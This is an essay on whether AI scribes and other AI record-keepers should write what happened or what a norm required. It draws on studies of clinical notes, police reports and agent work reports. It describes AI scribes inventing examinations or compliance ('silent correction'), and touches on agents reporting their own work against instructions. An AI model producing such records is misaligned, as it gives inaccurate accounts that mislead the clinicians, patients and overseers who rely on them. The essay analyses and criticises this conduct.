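# Should an AI That Keeps Records Write What Happened or What Should Have Happened?

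## What it means for a record to follow events or to follow a norm

AI systems now write records that people used to write, including notes of medical consultations, transcripts, police reports and accounts of finished work. A record's *source* is the events themselves or the audio, page or log that captured them, and the record is *faithful* when the source supports its statements. Most of these events also fall under a *norm*, a standard for what should happen, such as a clinical guideline, a legal requirement or an instruction. When events depart from the norm (a *deviation*), the record can follow either the events or the norm.

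In a hypothetical yearly diabetes review, the guideline includes a foot examination, because diabetes can damage the nerves and blood vessels in the feet and a patient may not feel a sore. The doctor is running late, spends the visit on blood sugar and a new tablet, and never looks at the feet. An AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, writes "feet examined, normal", and the doctor signs the note.

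Real products make errors of this sort. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in three AI scribes already in use, includes a note from a telephone consultation that reported examination findings as observed, though no examination took place. UTHealth Houston's *Trust, But Verify!*, guidance for people who audit AI-drafted notes, describes a scenario close to the foot case, in which a routine follow-up visit includes no heart examination but the draft records a regular heart rhythm and no swelling in the legs. It adds that such a line could support a bigger bill than the visit warrants.

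### How an AI scribe makes a note

An AI scribe's microphone picks up the conversation, and software separates the speakers and transcribes their speech. A large language model then turns the transcript into a structured note. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation from England, distinguishes this step from the audio equipment that precedes it. In *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, Ursin and Salloch (2026) argue that a scribe is more than a transcription tool because the model selects and rearranges material from the transcript.

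The signer handles the rest of the process, reviewing the draft and taking responsibility for it. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing – The AI Scribe* describes the usual workflow, in which the draft contains a history, a list of symptoms by body system, an examination section (often built from a template) and the clinical reasoning. The doctor should read all of it, remove anything fabricated and sign a statement such as "I personally performed the services described". The system then locks the note. Some products keep no audio, so the signed note may be the only surviving account of the visit.

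The scribe works only from sound. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) studied 17 family doctors around Toronto in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, shadowing five and having the other twelve walk through their routine. The doctors had to say their examination findings aloud if they wanted them in the note. When patients pointed and said "here", one doctor had to ask them to name the spot. Another found that a note left out a patient's metastatic cancer, which doctor and patient both knew about but hadn't mentioned.

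In the foot case, software can't determine from the recording whether the doctor examined the feet in silence or not at all. A draft faithful to the audio therefore has no foot finding, and the doctor, who was in the room, adds one if the feet were examined. Even if the doctor did look and the feet were normal, a draft that said "Feet examined, normal" would be true only by luck, because nothing in the recording supports it.

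A human scribe in doubt can ask. An AI scribe settles unclear speech without telling the doctor, the lawyer Jennifer Geetter told Healthcare Dive.

Other records also have a source and a norm. A transcriber's source is a page or a recording, and the norm may be correct spelling or a correct sum. Software that drafts police reports can use body-camera audio as its source, and the norm is the set of steps the law requires of the officer, such as giving a warning before questioning. An AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself, often finishes by reporting what it did. Its source is the log of its actions, and its norm is the instruction it received, for instance to run every test before stopping. In this case, the agent is recording its own conduct.

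### The shopper's list and the detective's list

The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe gave the classic illustration of the difference in section 32 of *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry, the two reach the checkout with the same items on their lists.

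The difference is clear when a list and the basket disagree. Suppose the shopping list has butter on it and the man has bought margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and he corrects it by changing what is in the basket. Anscombe thought it absurd for him to cross out "butter" and write "margarine" instead. But if the detective has written "butter" for the margarine, the mistake is in his list, and he corrects it by changing the word.

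Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. The detective's list has word-to-world fit because its words, like those of any assertion, are supposed to match how things are. The shopper's list has world-to-word fit because, as with a command, things are supposed to be made to match the words. The wording alone doesn't determine which kind of list it is, since "Feet examined" could be an item on a clinic's checklist or a finding in a patient's notes.

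The guideline in the foot case is like a shopping list, while the findings in the note are like a detective's record of what the shopper buys. A recorder who confuses them is like a detective who sees the shopper put margarine in the basket but writes "butter" because butter was on the shopping list. This makes the detective's list false and leaves the margarine in the basket. Anyone at home who compares the two lists will find that they agree and have no reason to send the shopper back. Similarly, the feet in the clinic remain unexamined, and the next doctor, finding a recent normal result, has less reason to look at them.

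Even when the shopping list happens to be right, a detective's copy of it is no evidence of what is in the basket, because he would have written the same thing whatever the man bought. Similarly, if a scribe wrote "feet examined, normal" after every diabetes review, the line would be true after most visits to a careful doctor but would be no evidence that the doctor had examined anyone.

A clinical note contains both findings, which have to match what happened, and a plan ("recheck in March"), which later events are meant to match. Having both in one document makes them easy to confuse. In one of the errors in *One note in three*, a doctor was arranging a heart tracing (an ECG) with reception, if a slot was free, but the note recorded this plan as a completed ECG.

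### Work as prescribed and work as done

Workplace safety researchers draw a related distinction. A 2019 Hodges' Model blog post, *Fallacies of Work as Imagined*, quotes the safety specialist Steven Shorrock on how early ergonomists came to separate *le travail prescrit*, the work procedures prescribe, from *le travail réalisé*, the work people actually do. Hollnagel's *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (2017) traces the idea to French ergonomics of the 1950s and contrasts work-as-done with work-as-imagined, people's assumptions about how work should go. Shorrock's *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed* (2020) treats what people say or write about work as a separate category. In these terms, the guideline is work as prescribed, the visit is work as done, and the note is work as disclosed.

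In Anscombe's butter example, the list is right and the shopper has made a mistake. At work, it is often unclear whether the norm or the worker is wrong. Hollnagel argues that nobody can prescribe work precisely, because every procedure assumes conditions that may not hold on the day. He treats the gap between imagined and actual work as information about how people work and what could be improved. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams likewise use the two concepts to compare expected with actual work, without insisting that either is right. The doctor may have skipped the woman's foot examination because a podiatrist saw her feet last week, or because the clinic allows ten minutes for a review that takes twenty. A manager can find out only if the notes show which examinations doctors skip and when. "Deviation" here therefore means only that the event and the norm differ, and implies no blame.

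People were recording things that hadn't happened long before software wrote records for them. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which observers followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient encounters. The doctors believed the study was about how they used their time. Their notes contained checkable examination findings for 1,429 body systems, and the observers could confirm 760 of them, or 53.2%.

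The observers were more often unable to confirm findings about parts of the body unrelated to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, they could not confirm 27 of 33 documented ear, nose and throat examinations, compared with 3 of 55 abdominal or genitourinary ones. The doctors probably examined what was relevant to the complaint and used automatic text to fill in the rest. US payment rules had tied reimbursement to documentation since 1995, and electronic records had made such text common. The sample is small and comes from a single training programme, and three of the original twelve doctors withdrew once they learned the study's real purpose. Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that the notes AI scribes replace were faithful.

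### What counts as silent correction

*Silent correction* means changing a record so that a deviation appears as compliance, with no sign of the change. A first draft has no earlier version, so we compare it with what the source supports. Silent correction doesn't require intent. A scribe that produced the foot line out of habit, with no representation of any guideline, would still have made one. Ursin and Salloch call much the same thing "hallucinated compliance", where a note contains standard sections describing things nobody discussed or performed.

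Comparing what happened with what the norm required gives four situations, each with two possible records. The cell in bold is the one at issue.

| What happened | What the norm required | Record: "feet examined, normal" | Record: no foot examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor examined the feet; normal | Examination | Faithful | Omission of work done |
| Doctor did not examine the feet | Examination | **Silent correction** | Faithful; deviation stays visible |
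| Doctor examined the feet; normal | Nothing | Faithful | Omission of work done |
| Doctor did not examine the feet | Nothing | Invention with no norm behind it | Faithful |

The foot case is an error of commission, since the draft contains something that did not happen. An omission can also make a record follow the norm instead of events, when the norm forbids something that happened. If an officer questions a suspect before giving the required warning, a report that leaves out the early questions makes the interview look lawful.

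Random invention can look just like this. In another case from *One note in three*, the patient's first name was inaudible on the recording, but the note used a specific name throughout. No norm favours one name over another, so the name was simply made up. A single note will rarely show which kind of error it contains, because "feet examined, normal" could also be an accident, so the evidence has to come from many notes. Accidental errors should make doctors look less careful than they were in some notes and more careful in others, whereas errors that follow a norm mostly make doctors look more compliant than they were.

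Some invented details fall between padding and silent correction. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), language models rewrote patients' own accounts of an illness in clinical prose. Of the rewrites of accounts in patients' voices, 34% gave a numeric age that the account did not contain, typically eight years off. Stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies" were also common. The invented age fills a slot that documents of this type usually have and doesn't cover up anyone's lapse, so it would be padding. But a line about allergies in a real clinical note implies that somebody asked, as clinicians are supposed to, so filling that slot would be silent correction.

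Tidying is another case, and most of it is harmless. The marking instructions in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on checking AI clinical notes, list changes that a reviewer should accept. A patient's "my back hurts when I bend over" may become "back pain worse with flexion", because the source supports the new wording. A less comfortable item allows the note to expand the doctor's "heart sounds clear" to "no murmurs, gallops, or rubs". This is defensible because the doctor did listen to the heart and the general finding covers the specific ones, but a reader might think the doctor listened for each one separately. If the doctor had not listened to the heart at all, the same phrase would belong in the bold cell.

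Following a norm can also be confused with correcting a source that is wrong about the world. Research on automatic summarisation separates *faithful* text, which the source supports, from *factual* text, which is true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people assess machine summaries on both counts and found substantial unsupported content in the summaries from every model they tested. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) showed that much of this unsupported content is true and argued that it can help readers by giving background.

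Suppose an old letter dates the Battle of Waterloo to 1816. A summary for someone who wants to know about the battle is better with 1815, ideally with a note about the change. A transcription is for someone who wants to know what the letter-writer wrote, so the mistake is itself the event being recorded. Replacing it without notice is a silent correction, which follows a norm, the right answer, instead of the event. Whether to correct the date therefore depends on what the record is a record of. The foot line would be wrong even in a summary, because it is false about the world as well as unfaithful to the recording. General knowledge is enough to correct the date of Waterloo, but it cannot establish whether one doctor looked at one patient's feet.

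### Three positions

One view is that an AI recorder should write only what happened. Its draft would then have no foot finding, and other people would make any comparison with the guideline. A second view is that norms should help shape the record, because notes and reports are also used in treatment, payment and court cases, and a bare account of events may serve those uses badly. A third view is that the record of events should stay as it is and the system should add a *flag*, a visible mark or message showing the doctor that the guideline includes a foot examination and the recording contains none.

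## The case for recording only what happened

People who hold the strict view think an AI recorder should write only what happened. They object to letting a guideline influence a note before anyone compares the two, but not to guidelines themselves. Their argument starts with the uses of records, most of which depend on the entries that silent correction removes.

### What people use records for

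The record's most immediate user is the next clinician. In *What should be documented*, CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's medical institutions, asks doctors to imagine taking over an unfamiliar patient and to record what they would want to find. Many of the items it lists concern deviations, such as missed appointments, failures to follow instructions, and a doctor's reasons for not following a consultant's written recommendation.

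Suppose a patient mentions that he takes his blood pressure tablets every other day because he can't afford them daily, but the scribe writes "taking tablets as prescribed". The next doctor sees high blood pressure in a man who seems to be on a full dose, and she may well add a second drug that he can't afford either. If the scribe had written what he said, she would look for a cheaper tablet instead. She can already see from the prescription what he should be taking, so the record is most useful to her when he is doing something else.

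Hospitals also learn from notes in bulk. Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, call the moment when a visit becomes data the "first mile" of documentation. Quality measures, disease registries, models that predict which patients will fall ill and the next generation of AI tools all draw on these notes. One large practice group produced more than 2.5 million notes with AI scribes within a year of adopting them. Togunwa and Platt accept that doctors' own notes were already flawed, partly because doctors copy old text forward. But they worry that a scribe's errors may be harder to notice, so reviewers miss them, and more alike from visit to visit, so they don't cancel out.

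They argue that this danger exists but don't measure it, and they acknowledge that few studies have traced a scribe's errors into later analyses. Their closest precedent, which did not involve AI scribes, is a sepsis-prediction model that performed poorly at Michigan Medicine. They attribute its poor performance partly to variation in documentation.

Records also let patients, employers and courts hold people to account. According to *What should be documented*, 20% of cases involve at least one documentation failure, which makes the defendant unlikely to win a case they would otherwise probably have won. A doctor might therefore want every line of the template filled, but once a patient's lawyer shows that a scribe fills in the foot line whether or not the doctor examined the foot, the line stops protecting even the doctors who did.

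### What a hospital would learn from altered notes

Suppose a guideline recommends a certain drug before an operation. Of 1,000 patients, 600 receive the drug, and 60 of them (10%) have complications. Of the 400 who don't receive it, 80 (20%) have complications. From faithful notes, the hospital would find 60% adherence to the guideline and a gap of 10 percentage points in favour of the drug. (It would still have to check that the two groups were alike to begin with.)

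Suppose the scribe wrongly records half of the 400 as having received the drug, and that these 200 patients are typical of their group, so 40 of them have complications. The notes then show 800 patients with the drug, 100 of whom had complications, and 200 without it, 40 of whom did. Adherence appears to be 80%, and the gap in complication rates falls to 7.5 percentage points. The drug looks less useful than it is, and the hospital has less reason to ask why its staff skip it.

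The same errors can protect a bad guideline. In the lower half of the table, the complication rates are reversed and the drug does harm.

| | Adherence | Complications with the drug | Complications without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug helps: what happened | 60% | 60 of 600 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 10 points |
| Drug helps: altered notes | 80% | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 7.5 points |
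| Drug harms: what happened | 60% | 120 of 600 (20%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 10 points |
| Drug harms: altered notes | 80% | 140 of 800 (17.5%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 7.5 points |

In general, if *T* patients received the drug and the scribe wrongly records *m* typical untreated patients as treated, the gap shrinks by a factor of *T*/(*T* + *m*), here 600/800, or three quarters. These errors can't make a harmful drug look helpful, but they make the harm harder to detect. In a hospital with a quarter as many patients and the same rates, the true gap in the harmful case would be about 2.3 standard errors, enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance. In the altered notes, it would be about 1.5 standard errors and would fail the test. If the scribe recorded all the untreated patients as treated, the hospital would have no comparison group.

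The results are more misleading if the false entries are not a random sample. Doctors might correct the notes of patients who had complications, leaving the scribe's errors only in the notes of patients who recovered well. Suppose that in the harmful case all 200 false entries belong to patients without complications. The notes then show complications in 120 of 800 patients with the drug (15%) and in 40 of 200 without it (20%), so a drug that doubles the complication rate appears to protect patients.

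A statistician who knew the pattern of the errors could recover the true totals. To learn the pattern, she would need the source for at least a sample of visits, and some scribes keep no audio. Even if she corrected the totals perfectly, she couldn't tell a surgeon which of the 800 patients had received the drug.

### Rules that already demand accuracy

Professional rules mostly support recording only what happened. In the UK, the General Medical Council's *Good medical practice* requires doctors to keep clear, accurate and legible records, made at the time of the events or soon afterwards. *What should be documented* likewise recommends contemporaneous notes with a time and date on every entry. The timing matters because a doctor who writes up her morning in the evening may fill gaps in her memory with what she usually does. A scribe that drafts the note minutes after the visit easily meets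 this requirement. But writing promptly only protects against forgetting. It doesn't stop a scribe from filling gaps out of habit, and the false foot line would be just as prompt and legible as a true one.

Clinical trials have more detailed rules. Under ICH E6(R3), the current (2025) version of the international guideline on good clinical practice, a trial's source records should be attributable to whoever made them, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate and complete. Investigators must also document departures from the trial's protocol and explain the important ones. As in the drug example, the reason is that a trial exists to find out what a treatment does, and recording patients under the wrong label makes that harder.

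Billing the government for services that nobody performed can be illegal. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who knowingly submits a false claim to a government programme, or knowingly makes a false record that matters to one, can owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and prosecutors don't have to prove a specific intent to defraud. A clinic that bills for one invented examination by honest mistake hasn't broken this law, but it would have a much weaker defence if it learned that its scribe invents examinations and kept billing for them.

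All these duties bind people and organisations. An AI scribe has no medical licence to lose, so responsibility for its draft passes to the person who signs it. *What should be documented* warns signers never to countersign a note they haven't read. The rules forbid silent correction, but they leave open whether a scribe should add a flag, because an accurate record would satisfy them with or without one. The trial rules go beyond the strict view, because they require the investigator to identify a deviation as a deviation.

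### What AI developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced a version organised around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026. One of the values, as listed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), is "Be honest and transparent". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By that standard, a scribe with only the audio should not write the foot line, because it doesn't know whether the doctor examined the feet.

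Another passage in the new version, which Mowshowitz quotes, comes closer to silent correction. It concerns requests that a user might regret on reflection, such as sending an angry email. The model may mention the possible regret, but its guess about what the user will come to want does not count as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI wrote this about decisions rather than records, but a scribe that fills in the examination a doctor would normally do makes a very similar mistake, because it treats a prediction about the doctor as something the doctor has done.

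Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec had rules that apply more directly to records. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes one from early 2025: "Do not lie, either by making untrue statements or by omitting important context." The October version, *Model Spec* (2025), states that a model that can't fulfil an instruction "should be explicit about this". If a clinic's template has a line for the feet and the recording contains nothing to put there, a scribe following this rule would say so in the draft.

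Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude and describes itself as the final authority on that vision. The January 2026 text says Claude "should basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone" it interacts with. This includes intentionally creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. Part of the reason, in a passage that Mowshowitz discusses in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that honesty is central to human ethics. Anthropic adds that Claude's position and influence in society also matter. This second reason has some force in record-keeping, because a model with a bad habit can spoil the notes of every clinic that uses it, while a doctor with the same habit spoils her own.

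Anthropic's rule doesn't fit silent correction perfectly, because "lying" and "active deception" suggest intent, and a scribe can write the foot line without intending to deceive. Medical rules avoid this problem because they apply to the document, which is inaccurate no matter how it was produced.

A scribe's draft can mislead the doctor even if the statements in it are hers. One could argue that they are, because the scribe writes in her voice and the model has merely ghostwritten a line like "I examined the feet." Anthropic does treat what it calls performative assertions, such as arguing as devil's advocate or playing a character, differently from sincere ones. But the doctor opens the draft expecting a summary of the recording, so anything in it that the recording doesn't support misleads her before she has asserted anything to anyone.

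According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's newest list of values treats following relevant professional norms as part of acting with care. For a scribe, the relevant norm is to write down what took place. Examining a diabetic patient's feet is also a professional norm, but it applies to how a doctor conducts a visit, so it doesn't justify recording an exam that didn't happen.

Both companies' documents are shopping lists in Anscombe's sense, because they set out how models should behave, not how they do behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI, quoting the company's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution and that some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit the document. A hospital buying a scribe therefore can't rely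 on either document as proof of what the product will write.

### Every record leaves something out

A critic of the strict view can point out that no record contains everything that happened. A ten-minute visit includes small talk and repetition, so someone has to choose what goes into the note, and norms are the obvious guide. In a diabetes review, a scribe pays attention to remarks about feet because clinicians have decided that feet matter in diabetes. If norms shape the note from the start, keeping them out looks impossible.

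The strict view is compatible with most of this. A norm may determine what a record covers, as long as each entry reports what happened. *Good medical practice* itself lists what a patient's record should usually include, such as relevant findings, decisions and treatments. Likewise, a diabetes guideline can justify including a line about the feet in the record of every review, but not writing "normal" there when the recording has no finding.

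A record can still mislead through what it leaves out, even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a patient reads out ten blood sugar results, seven within the target range and three above it, and the scribe includes only the seven. Every number in the note is correct, but the next doctor will think the patient's diabetes is under control. So the strict view also needs a rule that record-keepers choose what to include by topic and never by result. They can check this by asking whether they would have included an item if it had come out the other way. The scribe may leave out blood sugar if the visit was about a sprained ankle, but if it includes the good readings, it has to include the bad ones.

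Readers also need to know how to interpret a gap. Nurses on some wards chart by exception, recording only departures from an expected standard. On those wards a blank entry means everything was normal, so a scribe that leaves out a deviation has in effect recorded compliance. In the foot case, a blank leaves the question open. An omission that is harmless in one clinic can therefore silently correct the record in another, and a ban on unsupported statements won't catch it.

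The strict view is much clearer about what a scribe must not add than about what it must keep, and some omissions are harder to prevent by rule. Togunwa and Platt describe concerns among clinicians at Mass General Brigham and Emory, two American health systems, that notes from scribes could become formulaic and miss "soft data" such as a patient's mood or uncertainty. When a woman hesitates before agreeing that she takes her tablets, the hesitation is part of what happened, and it may be the most useful thing she conveyed. If a scribe writes only "takes tablets daily", her words fully support the note, but the hesitation is lost.

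### When an accurate record hurts someone

Faithful records can also harm the people in them. A patient may not want every future doctor, or an insurer, to read about his drinking. A note that he "failed to comply" with treatment can stay in his file for years and affect how strangers treat him. Doctors also have reason to worry, since a record of a skipped examination may be used in a lawsuit even when the omission hurt nobody.

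Much of this harm comes from judgements and irrelevant details, which the strict view doesn't require. *What should be documented* tells doctors to leave out derogatory remarks, to include social and economic information only where it bears on care, and to put patients' impressions in quotation marks. Calling the man with the blood pressure tablets "non-compliant" judges him and leaves out his reason. "Takes tablets every other day because of cost" is what he told the doctor, and it is kinder, more accurate and something the next doctor can act on.

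Under the same advice, doctors in conflict with colleagues should summarize events factually without blaming whoever treated the patient before. They should also keep incident reports out of the patient's record, though the record can include clinically relevant facts about the incident. This separates what happened from whose fault it was, as the strict view would. It also suits an insurer like CRICO, which warns that critical remarks may prompt patients to consider suing even when no one was negligent. But a patient who was treated badly might prefer a record that made the criticism easier to find.

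Other facts are accurate and relevant but still damaging. An anaesthetist needs to know how much a patient drinks, but that information can harm the patient if his employer sees it, however it is worded. Under the strict view, the remedy is to restrict who can read the record. This protects the patient and still gives the anaesthetist the truth, whereas a false entry would deceive the anaesthetist as well as the employer. But access controls can fail, and a patient who has seen them fail may stop telling doctors about his drinking. His record could then be wrong about how much he drinks even though it accurately reports what he said, and he would bear the risk.

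Doctors can respond in the same way. A scribe works from what people say aloud, so a doctor who expects a reprimand for every missing foot examination can say "feet look fine" to a patient who still has his shoes on. The scribe will write this down and the recording will support it, but the note will be as false as if the scribe had invented it. A clinic can make this less likely if, before using its notes to discipline anyone, it uses them to find out why doctors skip the examination, and lengthens the appointment if ten minutes is too short.

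## The case for letting norms shape the record

If a doctor says "feet look fine" to a patient who still has his shoes on, a note that repeats this can match the recording and still be false. People who want norms to help shape records argue against deferring to the recording because it captures only part of the visit. A writer who knows how good clinicians work may produce a truer and more useful note than one who knows only what people said. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, points out that a scribe's draft is already not a direct record of the visit. If software will reshape the conversation in any case, clinical standards seem a better guide than none.

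### The note as a professional's judgement

Doctors want a professional note, not a transcript. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues asked 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, why they edited a commercial AI scribe's drafts. Twenty-six talked about making notes more professional or quicker to review. One doctor asks patients about "black stool" but wants the note to read "patient denies melena", the medical term for the black stool that bleeding in the gut can cause. The recording fully supports that wording, even though nobody says "melena" during the visit.

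Other edits restored uncertainty that the scribe had left out. Some clinicians complained that it recorded a diagnosis as definite when they had said "possibly". Clinical norms require doctors to state how sure they are, so an editor who follows those norms here also makes the note more faithful to what the doctor said.

Wording matters even more in psychiatry. *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice* (Roth and Ayers, 2026) describes five functions of a psychiatric note: it informs colleagues, justifies the bill, protects the doctor legally, addresses the patient (who in the US has had a right to immediate access since 2021) and helps the psychiatrist think. A psychiatrist may deliberately write the looser "cluster B traits" instead of "borderline personality disorder" because the patient is still coming to terms with the diagnosis or because the diagnosis may change. "Patient denies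 suicidal ideation" implies that the psychiatrist asked and the patient said no, while "does not endorse suicidal ideation" leaves open whether the psychiatrist asked. A scribe that replaced the second phrase with the first, in what looks like a change of style, could record a question the psychiatrist never asked.

In *Clinician as editor*, Altschuler, Huntington and colleagues (2024) argue that the clinical note was never a purely factual record. In the early 19th century, doctors wrote long narratives about individual patients, and later generations replaced these with forms and shared terminology. On this view, norms have always shaped clinical notes, so an AI scribe has no norm-free version to return to.

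These arguments support letting doctors shape notes, but they give much less support to letting software do it. A doctor who has seen the patient has a judgement to record, whereas a scribe works from a recording and from what doctors usually conclude. Roth and Ayers point out that psychiatrists assess movement and eye contact by watching, and rarely describe them aloud because doing so could disturb the conversation. In their hypothetical example, a patient's depression is getting worse and has visibly affected her body, but she answers questions coherently. From her answers, the scribe infers "normal psychomotor activity", which reads like a professional's judgement, and then drafts a plan suited to an outpatient. Because the finding and the plan fit together, the psychiatrist may accept both.

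### Repairing slips of the tongue

Hansard, the official report of debates in the British Parliament, isn't strictly verbatim. Its reporters leave out repetitions and correct obvious mistakes, but they keep whatever adds to the meaning of a speech. Few readers feel deceived when the reporters leave out a false start.

A scribe can make similar repairs. Suppose a patient complains about his right knee, and the doctor says "left knee swollen" but then orders an X-ray of the right knee. A scribe that writes "right knee" changes her word but probably makes the note more faithful, because the note is about the knee, and the rest of the recording is stronger evidence of which knee she meant than that one word. This repair relies on evidence from the same visit, whereas writing "feet examined" when nobody mentions feet relies on what doctors do at other visits.

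Even the knee is less certain than it looks, because the doctor may have compared both knees and found unexpected swelling in the left one. The scribe should ask her which knee she meant, since she can answer in seconds and a mistake could send a surgeon to the wrong leg.

A court transcript has to keep mistakes, just as a transcription of the letter about Waterloo does. If a witness says "left", the transcript should record "left" even if everyone knows she meant "right", because a lawyer may want to question her about it. Hansard's reporters likewise don't replace a minister's wrong figure with the right one. The minister has to issue a correction, which readers can see.

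Tidying speech into standard phrases also risks recording the usual answer instead of the one the speaker gave. *Lost in transcription* (Treloar, Ting and colleagues, 2025) compared films of 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals with the notes junior doctors wrote. One patient said, "I still feel nauseous… it's very uncomfortable". Her note read "Denies nausea or vomiting" and "Feeling well in herself", which a reader would take for ordinary medical shorthand.

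### Norms that improve a record

If a note says that a patient "claims" his pain is eight out of ten, the next doctor may suspect him of exaggerating. A norm against stigmatising language would have the note say "reports" instead, which is fairer and loses no information. An AI scribe may need such a norm more than a careful doctor does, because Altschuler and colleagues warn that these systems learn phrasing from medical notes and internet text that contain social biases, and can introduce judgemental language.

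As with the "non-compliant" patient, the norm should change the label but not what the record says happened. "Patient was aggressive" can become "patient shouted and threw a chair", but changing it to "patient was upset" would omit what the patient did.

Norms can also improve care before anyone writes the record. In *Experiences of a Novel Structured Foot Examination Form for Patients With Diabetes*, health professionals described how a form's structure kept their attention on the feet and highlighted existing guidelines. They also used it to teach patients about foot care. During the visit, such a form guides action, as Anscombe's shopping list does. The doctor sees an empty line and asks the patient to take his shoes off. Filling in that line after the patient has gone home can't get his feet examined.

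### What silence on a recording means

The remaining argument is statistical, and it is the only one that could justify the foot line. A microphone misses silent actions, so a scribe that records only what it hears will leave out many examinations that took place. What doctors usually do is evidence of what this doctor did, so a scribe that ignores it loses useful information.

Suppose doctors examine the feet in 90% of diabetes reviews and say the finding aloud in 60% of the reviews in which they do. In 1,000 reviews, the scribe then hears a finding in 540. In another 360, the doctor examines the feet in silence, and in the last 100 she doesn't examine them. The scribe hears nothing about feet in 460 reviews, and the probability that the doctor examined them in one of these is

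0.36 / (0.36 + 0.10) = 0.36 / 0.46 ≈ 78%.

So if the scribe has to guess, it should guess "examined". It will make 100 errors, while a scribe that leaves the line blank will omit 360 real examinations. A doctor who finds an ulcer will also almost certainly mention it, so if she examined the feet without comment, they were probably normal.

The scribe's guess is wrong in 22% of the silent reviews. The problem is that these are exactly the reviews in which the doctor didn't examine the patient's feet.

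| When the scribe hears nothing, it… | False "examined" entries | Real examinations left out | Examination rate in the notes (true rate 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the line blank | 0 | 360 | 54% |
| writes "examined" | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| asks the doctor, who answers correctly | 0 | 0 | 90% |

Blank notes also mislead a manager who takes every blank for a missed examination. But a reader who knows how often doctors examine feet and how often they mention it can work out the 78% and adjust it for what she knows about this doctor or patient. Once the scribe has written "examined", she can't tell which reviews were ones where the doctor said nothing, so she can't undo the guess. The error can also reinforce itself, because an auditor would count a recorded foot examination in 100% of reviews, and anyone who used that figure in the formula would conclude that silence always means "examined".

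The 90% is also generous. NHS England's *National Diabetes Audit Core Report 1* shows that in 2024–25, 77.7% of people in England with type 2 diabetes (or a rarer type) had a foot assessment recorded, as did 66.8% of people with type 1. These are yearly figures for recorded assessments, so they are only a rough guide to what happens in one review. If we put them into the formula and keep the 60%, the probability that a patient was examined when the record is silent would be 58% for the first group and 45% for the second, which means a patient with type 1 would more likely not have been examined.

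Averages also hide differences between doctors. If one doctor examines feet in only a fifth of her reviews, then she did the exam in just 9% of the reviews where it goes unmentioned (0.08/0.88). A scribe that relied on the 90% average would give her the same perfect record as her most careful colleague.

People who fill in forms by hand also leave ambiguous blanks. In *Knowledge, attitudes and practices on diabetic foot care among nurses in Kimberley*, a South African survey, more than half of the nurses said they didn't record foot examinations in patients' files, though most agreed that the files should include them. The paper's discussion still repeats the maxim that an undocumented examination probably didn't happen, which is a poor inference where nurses examine feet without recording it.

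### How human records compare with what happened

Doctors and nurses filled gaps like these long before AI scribes did, and they had less excuse because they knew what they had done. In the emergency departments that Berdahl and colleagues studied, observers could confirm barely half of the documented examinations. The researchers also checked the "review of systems", in which a doctor asks about symptoms in up to 14 body systems. In 97 of 177 notes, doctors used a shortcut such as "all other systems negative". If the shortcut is counted as a claim to have covered all 14, the recordings confirmed 755 of 1,961 documented systems, or 38.5%. Even without the shortcut, they confirmed only 54.2%. Doctors who used it had typically discussed five systems.

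Human scribes helped write about half of these notes. Berdahl and colleagues found that observers confirmed 53.6% of the documented examinations when a scribe had helped and 52.8% when none had. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, but using scribes clearly didn't solve the problem.

Weiner, Wang and colleagues, in *How accurate is the medical record?*, sent actors posing as patients to 36 doctors with hidden recorders. They compared 105 notes with the recordings and found 181 documented findings that had not taken place and 455 findings that the doctors had left out. Some of the 181 may have been silent examinations, which the audio would have missed. Most errors were omissions, which we would not expect if doctors were simply padding their notes.

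Older research points the same way. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a 2009 systematic review, includes two studies that compared records with observed or recorded consultations across a range of actions. The records' *sensitivity*, how often they included an action the clinician had performed, was a median of 60% in one study and 83% in the other. Their *specificity*, how often they correctly omitted an action the clinician had not performed, was 90% and 97%. A scribe that writes "examined" after every silent review has a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of zero, so it is much worse than those human records at showing what clinicians skipped.

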